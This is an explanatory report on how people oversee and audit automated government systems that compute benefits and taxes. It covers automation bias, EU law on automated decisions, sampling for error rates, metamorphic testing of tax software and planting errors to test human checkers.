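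The result is less reassuring for people whom a tool wrongly singles out, because workers still investigated most of the cases mistakenly given the mandatory label. Below the top range of scores, workers also showed no clear tendency to correct overstated scores. Most of the scoring errors were also small.

Workers could correct a case without realising that the score was wrong. For example, someone who had heard a worrying account on the phone might have investigated regardless of the score on the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, because they would have seen the zeros. They also point out the risk that workers would have trusted the displayed data and stopped opening the original records.

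Workers had the call and direct access to the county's records, which still showed the correct values for the facts that the model had read as zero. They had time to check those records and had learned to interpret them before the model existed. It is unclear whether people hired after the launch, who have always had a score to rely on, would do as well.

### What a checker needs

The hotline workers and the students with the rigged calculator differed most in what they could check the result against. Workers could compare the score with a phone call that the model had not processed, whereas students who retyped the sum got the same wrong answer. An official checking a benefit amount might usefully compare it with the claimant's payslip or with a person's calculation from the statute. A second screen that draws on the same database would repeat the error.

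Earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues links time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on automated advice. It also suggests that people rely on such advice less when they have to answer to others for their decisions. If an agency sets a quota of approvals per hour, staff may therefore approve amounts without checking them, because they have no time to read even good information.

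The official must also be able to change the result. Hotline workers rejected many mandatory labels even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval, so a modest obstacle does not prevent overrides. Australia's aged care assessors cannot change a funding level, however much they know about the person.

Rare errors make it harder to stay alert. If an official approves 40 awards a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong one will arrive about every 25 working days, and in between the official learns that checking finds nothing. Yet frequent errors do not always make people careful. Some of the Los Angeles caseworkers saw wrong advice on almost half of the questions, but nobody told them which answers were wrong, and they agreed with the chatbot about as often as the others did. They needed feedback to learn from the errors. An agency could provide it by adding cases with known errors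 to an official's queue and revealing the errors afterwards.

### What European law assumes

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, including one for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, so the article does not ban automatic benefit awards or tax bills outright.

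Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so agencies could try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes two bodies that tried to prevent this. An EU advisory body on data protection said that oversight must be "meaningful" and not "just a token gesture". Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said that a decision can still fall under Article 22 after a person has "rubber-stamped" it.

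In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender then refused her one. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply when an official at a benefits agency signs off a computed figure, if officials there almost always accept such figures. However, the case concerned two separate organisations, not two steps within one.

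Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Organisations that use high-risk systems must make sure the people overseeing them are competent. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the changes made in 2026 kept this duty.

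These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 postponed them for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. High-risk systems already in use by the new date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must eventually comply regardless.

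Most of the tools in the preceding cases would probably fall outside the AI Act. Its definition covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt and MiDAS applied such rules, so an identical European system would probably not count as AI. Australia's aged care algorithm is harder to classify, because people designed its steps but estimated some of its weights from data. A language model that read payslips for a benefits office would count as AI, but its role in the decision would determine whether it was high-risk.

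Article 22 applies regardless of the kind of software, because it depends on whether a person took part in the decision. A scheme like Robodebt in Europe would therefore have had to satisfy the data protection rules, but not the detailed requirements on automation bias and competent overseers.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies from around the world that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

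Green argues that these policies wrongly assume people can do the checking, an assumption research does not support. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to satisfy with a nominal reviewer. A right to ask for human review afterwards puts the burden on the person already harmed, who may not know about it. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. For instance, police in London judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the true rate, and American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial.

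Policies that call for meaningful oversight do not define the term precisely, but it generally means that the official understands the algorithm, is free to disagree with it and weighs all the relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

Frequent agreement with software that calculates amounts is a poor sign of rubber-stamping, although some guidance treats it as one. If the software is right 99 times in 100, a conscientious official will agree with it 99 times in 100, and someone who disagrees more often is introducing errors. Green argues that an agency should repair or abandon a tool that needs regular overrides, instead of relying on staff to catch its mistakes.

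The other objection is that a human check can make a bad tool look safe enough to adopt, and gives the agency somebody to blame when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy work by the investigators, who had made the immediate mistake but had not chosen the software. The chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

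### Testing the check before relying on it

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would have to show in writing that the use is acceptable, that the algorithm is accurate and open to inspection, and that the decision does not depend too much on individual judgment. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need experimental evidence that people can oversee the tool, first from tests with laypeople and then from tests with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use until the council has held a public discussion and approved it.

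Green's proposal is based on how much discretion a decision needs. When a decision needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would rely mostly on the software, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Calculating Ana's $600 from agreed facts fits this description, but deciding whether she deliberately hid her earnings does not. MiDAS combined these two kinds of decision.

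An agency could run a simple experiment of the sort Green wants by giving 50 officials a set of finished calculations, some with planted errors, and counting how many errors they caught and how many correct results they made wrong. It could also compare different screen designs. Green mentions evidence that people do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, but working out every award twice would use up much of the time the software saves.

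The main reply to Green is that people catch faults that no test anticipated. The hotline study is the clearest example, and Green acknowledges it as an exception, but there are others. Family lawyers found the missing debts in England's divorce form, a victim's family exposed Washington's faulty release dates, and employees in Michigan noticed that MiDAS classified late filing alone as fraud. Most overrides by US veterans' raters were also warranted, although the raters accepted an unknown number of errors.

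Most of Green's evidence also concerns a different task from calculating amounts. Many of the experiments asked people to judge predictions, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime, and statistical models are often better at that than people are. Checking a benefit is more manageable, because an official can work out the right answer from a payslip and the statute. But people may not check an answer even when they can. The students who accepted 60 as the difference between 1994 and 1942 also had everything they needed to find the right answer.

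The two positions are partly compatible. Green does not want agencies simply to remove people and let the software run alone, and an agency would need evidence like the hotline study before relying on its staff. A fault that appears after approval is a harder problem. The hotline's scores went wrong in the live data feed, so a laboratory test of the workers could have gone well without revealing the fault. Green also calls for monitoring after launch. At the hotline, tracking only how often workers overrode the tool would not have been enough to measure the fault. That required comparing the scores on their screens with scores recalculated from the records.

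## How to audit a system that computes amounts

An audit of benefits or taxes works much like the recalculation of the hotline's scores. Auditors work out what each person in a sample should have received or owed, compare it with what the agency paid or charged, and find out why the amounts differ. They then estimate how much money people gained and lost through the errors, have the agency correct past awards and tax bills, and test the system again after the repair.

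### Working out the correct amount

Auditors have to calculate the correct amount from the law itself, because the system's specification can contain the same mistake as the software, as with the outdated $300 exemption in Ana's case.

An agency's manual can also be wrong. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, checked an online tool that tells people in Pennsylvania which benefits they may qualify for. The state's manual for cash assistance still described a programme that the legislature had ended the month before.

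Auditors need to establish the facts with the same care. If they take Ana's earnings from the agency's database, instead of from her payslip and an interview, they test only the calculation.

Finding the correct amounts to compare with the system's results is usually the most expensive part of an audit. Even for one person's tax, finding the right answer is slow, costly and error-prone, according to *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025). Where the law is unclear, auditors could have two specialists each work out the amount, and report how often the two disagreed.

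### How many cases to check

If 2% of awards are wrong, the chance that 60 randomly chosen awards are all correct is 0.98^60, or about 30%. Finding no errors in a sample of 60 is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is below 2%. At that error rate, an agency would need to check 149 awards for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

| Share of awards that are wrong | Chance that 60 random cases show no error | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
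|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 30% | 149 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many awards the agency pays, provided the sample is a small part of the total, so a small agency needs almost as large a sample as a big one.

Measuring an error rate takes many more cases than finding one error. If auditors find 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.1%, and halving that range would take about four times as many cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that its overpayment rate for Universal Credit fell from 9.5% to 8.5% in 2025-26. The change was not statistically significant with 3,998 claims sampled, even though one percentage point of that benefit is worth about £790 million a year.

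### Sampling small groups and estimating the money

A hypothetical agency pays 10,000 awards a month, 9,000 of them to people with steady wages and 1,000 to the self-employed. A random sample of 200 awards would include only about 20 to the self-employed, too few to draw firm conclusions about that group. The auditors therefore draw a separate random sample from each group, a method called stratified sampling.

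| | Steady wages | Self-employed | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Sampled | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Awards each sampled case represents | 90 | 10 | |
| Errors in the sample | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Estimated wrong awards | 180 | 200 | 380 |
| Overpaid in the sample | $60 | $2,400 | |
| Underpaid in the sample | $40 | $800 | |
| Estimated total overpaid | $5,400 | $24,000 | $29,400 |
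| Estimated total underpaid | $3,600 | $8,000 | $11,600 |

The case error rate is 380 out of 10,000, or 3.8%. Dividing the 22 errors by the 200 sampled cases would give 11%, which is too high because the self-employed make up half the sample but only a tenth of the awards.

The two money totals add up to $41,000. If the agency pays $4 million a month, its payment error rate is about 1%.

A single error in a heavily weighted case can change such estimates considerably. One more error among the sampled people with steady wages would add 90 wrong awards to the estimate and raise the case error rate from 3.8% to 4.7%. In this example, stratifying makes the overall rate hardly more precise than an ordinary random sample of 200 would, but the auditors learn much more about the self-employed.

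A large agency may not be able to sample everything it pays. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions sampled benefits that made up 91% of its benefit spending in 2025-26. For the others, it reused rates from earlier years or, for benefits it had never measured, usually used a similar benefit's rate.

### Finding the cause

The UK Department for Work and Pensions sorts overpayments into fraud, claimant error and official error. Since 2018-19 the National Audit Office has objected to how the department classifies some of them. When a claimant misreports income from another benefit, the department may blame the claimant, although its own records show what it pays that person. Failures to take account of other benefits led to £62 million in overpayments in 2025-26.

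Some classifications remove errors from the headline figure. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, the Department for Work and Pensions counted £660 million in overpayments. It left out another £1,030 million because it could not reasonably expect the claimants to know they had to report a change. The official underpayment figure for all benefits, £1.2 billion, leaves out £3.7 billion that people did not receive because of their own mistakes. An audit can present these amounts separately, but readers need all of them to see how far payments differ from what people's circumstances would justify.

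To help with repairs, auditors need to separate mistakes in the facts, which may affect only one person, from faults in the rules or the code, which can affect many. Labels such as "official error" give little help with this.

### Correcting past awards and testing again

An agency can correct a faulty formula by rerunning old cases, provided it has kept the facts and can reconstruct the rules that applied at the time. If the fault was in the guidance to staff, people may have to reopen each file. This happened with Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after someone. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as overpaid because its guidance was flawed, and it pursued some of them for the debts. To find them, DWP will have to review 200,000 cases over about two years, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive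 new bank account check powers*.

After the repair, the auditors draw a new random sample. If the error rate has fallen from 4% to 2%, they need about 1,100 cases from before the repair and 1,100 from after it for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They can also keep every case that exposed a fault and rerun it whenever the software changes, which takes less work. This shows whether an old fault has returned, but it is unlikely to find a new one.

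### Why targeted reviews cannot give an error rate

By March 2025 Britain's Targeted Case Review had found something wrong in 243,600 of 1,149,940 Universal Credit claims, or 21%, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The department chose most of these claims with rules meant to find errors, so 21% is not the error rate for Universal Credit as a whole.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 claims look risky and 40 of those are wrong, while 90 of the other 900 are wrong. The error rate across all claims is 13%, but reviewers who examine only the risky claims will find errors in 40%. A better selection rule could raise that share to 60% without any change in how accurately the agency pays people.

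The share of British reviews that found an error fell from 32% in 2022-23 to 24% and then 20%. Claims may have become more accurate, the department may have moved on to a different mix of claims, or its thousands of new reviewers may have missed more errors. The programme started with lower-risk claims from the pandemic, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's page *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, so the 32% did not come from the claims most likely to be wrong.

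DWP's random sample for 2024-25 found errors in 24% of claims, a higher share than its targeted reviews found. The department told the National Audit Office that the two results are hard to compare, because the targeted reviews look for larger errors while the random sample counts anything above 10p. It also estimated that targeting raises the share of claims found wrong by about 12 percentage points. If that estimate compares claims reviewed in the same way, the targeted programme's staff would find errors in only about 8% to 12% of claims picked without targeting. The review method would then affect the error rate as much as the targeting does.

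DWP already includes some randomly chosen claims in the programme to look for new types of error. Publishing those results separately would give an error rate by the programme's own standard.

In 2026 the department began testing a machine learning model that helps choose claims for these reviews, though staff still decide what happens to each claim. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab fear the model could disadvantage some groups. They say earlier tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. If a larger share of reviews find errors with the model, it may be better at choosing claims, but that share will still not be an error rate.

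A fair trial would give reviewers a mixture of claims chosen by the model, by the existing rules and at random, without saying how each was chosen. The department does something similar with its older model for advance payments. Caseworkers receive high-risk requests mixed with a control group, without seeing the risk scores. The model was about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. The department also found that the model referred too many people aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals, relative to how often those referrals proved correct.

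Targeted reviews are also expensive. The programme cost about £358 million in its first three financial years, or roughly £310 a review. DWP estimates that the reviews saved £581 million in that period, or £1,168 million including later payments they will have prevented. Both figures depend on assumptions about how long each error would have continued.

The reviews also burden claimants. More than 900,000 reviews found nothing wrong, yet people typically have two weeks to send in evidence and can have their payments suspended if they miss the deadline. Little research has examined claimants' experience of the reviews. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, which they call the first empirical study of the scheme.

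### Testing the software itself

Auditors who review finished cases can find a software fault only if a case in their sample triggered it. Testers can look for faults more directly by entering invented cases, even before the software affects anyone.

The simplest test compares the software's answer with one a specialist worked out by hand. The US National Taxpayer Advocate, Nina Olson, used four fictitious taxpayers to test free tax programs for 2005. Several programs had no question about special relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina, so people who relied on them would have missed it. Such tests need few cases, but each case takes a specialist's time and covers only a situation somebody thought of.

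Many faults show up at thresholds. To check Ana's benefit calculation, a tester would enter earnings of $299, $300 and $301, because the award should start to fall just above $300. The tester would also try $1,900, where her $800 award reaches zero, and $1,901, where faulty code might produce a negative award.

Dates have thresholds too. If someone has one month from 31 January to appeal, the deadline could be 28 February or 1 March, depending on how the software rounds. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes a tool that analyses the code to check whether the choice of rounding can change a result. The tool can find the ambiguity, but a lawyer still has to decide which date the law means.

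### When nobody knows the right answer

Metamorphic tests compare related cases, so testers do not need to know the correct amount for any of them. If two taxpayers differ only in their deductions, the one with the larger deduction should not owe more tax. If the software charges that person more, at least one of the two results is wrong. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in 1998, and its main economic advantage is that once somebody has written down a relation like this, a computer can check it on millions of invented cases.

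The faults a test can find depend on which relation the testers choose. Testing that Ana's award never rises when her earnings rise would miss the misplaced bracket, because the faulty software still satisfies that relation. A better relation is that someone who earns $500 must get less than an otherwise identical person who earns nothing. The faulty software would fail this test because it would give both of them $800.

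In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 relations for US income tax, which are rules for how the results of related returns should compare. They tested four yearly versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free program, with thousands of random cases for each relation. In one test, two married couples had identical finances and earned too much for the earned income credit. Only one couple claimed the credit, but both should have received the same refund.

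The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test that applied to them. The 2020 version failed tests of seven relations, and the 2021 version failed tests of six. The table shows five of the relations.

| What should hold | Tests failed, 2019 | Tests failed, 2020 | Tests failed, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earned income credit for couples above the income limit | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| No earned income credit for married people who file separately | 0% | 82% | 0% (law changed) |
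| No education credit for married people who file separately | 0% | 80% | 94% |
| No education credit for couples with $180,000 or more | 0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Small medical expenses do not affect the refund | 0% | 0.04% | 20% |

In the second row, the program wrongly accepted the credit in 2020. Its answer became correct in 2021 without a repair, because the law began to allow the credit. A change in the law can just as easily make a correct program wrong, so agencies should repeat these tests whenever the law changes.

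The search was designed to find large violations, so the percentages are not error rates for real taxpayers. The faults in the first four rows would affect only someone who entered a credit they were not entitled to. That person would still be responsible, because the US Tax Court has ruled that even accidental misuse of tax software is no defence against penalties.

A failed metamorphic test is stronger evidence of a fault than a passed one is of correctness. In the 2020 version, the search found the most common faults in less than a tenth of a second but took about 70 seconds to find the rare one involving medical expenses. A metamorphic test can also miss a fault that changes both results by the same amount, and a relation that misstates the law will raise false alarms.

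False alarms are a particular problem with language models, where a tester may reword a document and expect the same answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examined 937 apparent failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real. For example, changing "paid fortnightly" to "paid regularly" in a description of Ana's job would remove a fact needed for the answer, so a different answer would not be a mistake.

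Metamorphic testing may still suit tax programs that AI writes. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) describes language model agents that turn legal documents into tax software and check it with metamorphic tests.

### Almost 69,000 test households in Pennsylvania

Where the rules are clear, auditors can write a second program from the law and compare its results with those of the official one. Pennsylvania refused to give Escher and Banovic the code of its screening tool, "Do I Qualify?", so they tested it through the public website. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science turned the eligibility rules for five benefits into code. The team created data for 68,983 realistic households, mainly from census data, and a script entered each one into the website in 11.5 seconds on average.

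The tool rejected every household for subsidised child care, although 3,198 of them (4.6%) were eligible under the strictest reading of the rules. The researchers entered ten of these households by hand to check that their script had not caused the rejections, and got the same result.

For free or cheaper school meals, the tool mostly erred by accepting households that did not qualify. It accepted 939 households that the researchers' program rejected, including a family of five whose income was $828,500 when the limit was $55,815.

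In food assistance, the tool missed at least 497 eligible households. One couple had an income of $39,000, and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The limit for their family of four was $41,200, but the rules exclude the earnings of a child of that age who is at school and lives with a parent. The tool rejected the family. When a researcher changed the son's earnings to zero, which should have made no difference, the tool accepted the family, showing that it had misapplied the rule.

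The study does not show how many people lost benefits, because the tool gives advice, not official decisions, and some people may apply despite a discouraging answer. The households also resembled Pennsylvania's population rather than the website's users. The audit checked only whether households qualified, not how much they should receive. Any difference between the two programs could come from a mistake in the researchers' code, so somebody has to investigate it.

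Outsiders can run such an audit without the agency's permission if the tool is public, but they can seldom audit the software that calculates actual awards. For instance, the barristers' magazine Counsel reports that DWP has not published Universal Credit's code, although a government standard requires it to.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes that people have a right to have a decision about them rerun with changed facts. This would not require disclosing the code. Ana could see what her award would be if she had earned $100 less. In 120 resolved legal cases about algorithms, people with some access to evidence won 93% of the time, while people without access won one case out of 11. Stewart cautions that stronger cases may have been more likely to obtain evidence, so the gap does not measure the effect of access.

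### Writing the statute as code

A second program is easier to check if its structure follows the law. *Catala* (2021) describes a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed for statutes. The programmer places each piece of code beside the legal text it implements and works through it with a lawyer.

Laws often state a general rule and add the exceptions later, perhaps many articles on. In most programming languages, a programmer has to combine them into one chain of conditions, which can be hard to compare with the statute. Catala lets the programmer keep the rule and its exceptions separate. If the law exempted $300 of a person's earnings, and a later article raised this to $500 for disabled people, each amount would appear beside its own article. If the legislature then changed one amount, the programmer would know which code to update.

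The designers wrote the whole calculation of French family benefits in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They compared the results of some test cases with the government's online simulator and found no discrepancy, which is reassuring only about the situations they tested. They also report that formal versions of the law have exposed bugs in existing software, though this comparison did not.

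According to *CUTECat* (2024), bugs in Louvois, the French army's payroll system, caused years of missed wages and overpayments, and some military families had to repay money years later.

Catala prevents some common programming mistakes, such as rounding errors from imprecise numbers. It cannot stop a lawyer and a programmer from agreeing on the wrong reading of an article, or a clerk from mistyping a wage. Researchers therefore built CUTECat, which generates test cases for Catala programs. It runs one case, records each condition, and then searches for facts that would change a condition's result. Someone still has to judge whether the resulting amounts are right. Using Catala mainly takes time from lawyers and programmers, who have to revise the code whenever the law changes.

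### Planting errors to test the checkers

None of these tests measures how well staff catch mistakes. To find out, an agency can mix planted errors and correct cases into their ordinary work.

Suppose auditors plant 200 wrong awards and 800 correct ones. The checkers fix 120 of the wrong awards (60%) and wrongly change 16 of the correct ones (2%). The next table applies those rates to 10,000 real awards.

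| | If 3.8% are wrong at first | If 2% are wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the check | 380 | 200 |
| Fixed by the checkers | 228 | 120 |
| Missed | 152 | 80 |
| Correct awards made wrong | 192 | 196 |
| Wrong after the check | 344 | 276 |

In the first case, checking 10,000 awards leaves only 36 fewer wrong ones. In the second, it leaves 76 more. These checkers reduce the number of errors only if more than about 3.2% of the awards are wrong to begin with. (The check could still be worthwhile if they fix errors of $300 and introduce errors of $5, so auditors should compare the money as well.)

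Auditors can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones the checkers missed. If checkers catch 60% of the planted errors and find 228 real ones, there were probably about 380 real errors, so they missed about 152. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the estimate will be too low. Auditors could make the planted errors realistic by copying mistakes found in random samples.

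Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the share that checkers catch. If they caught 12 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they caught 120 out of 200, the range would be 53% to 67%. But at ten minutes a case, 1,000 test cases would take about 170 hours of staff time. The agency must also remove the test cases before it sends out money or letters.

Auditors can also test quality reviewers by planting errors, though only of the kinds they already know about. For example, planting an unlawful letter among the US Department of Veterans Affairs' automated survivor claims could have exposed the weaker checklist for those cases.
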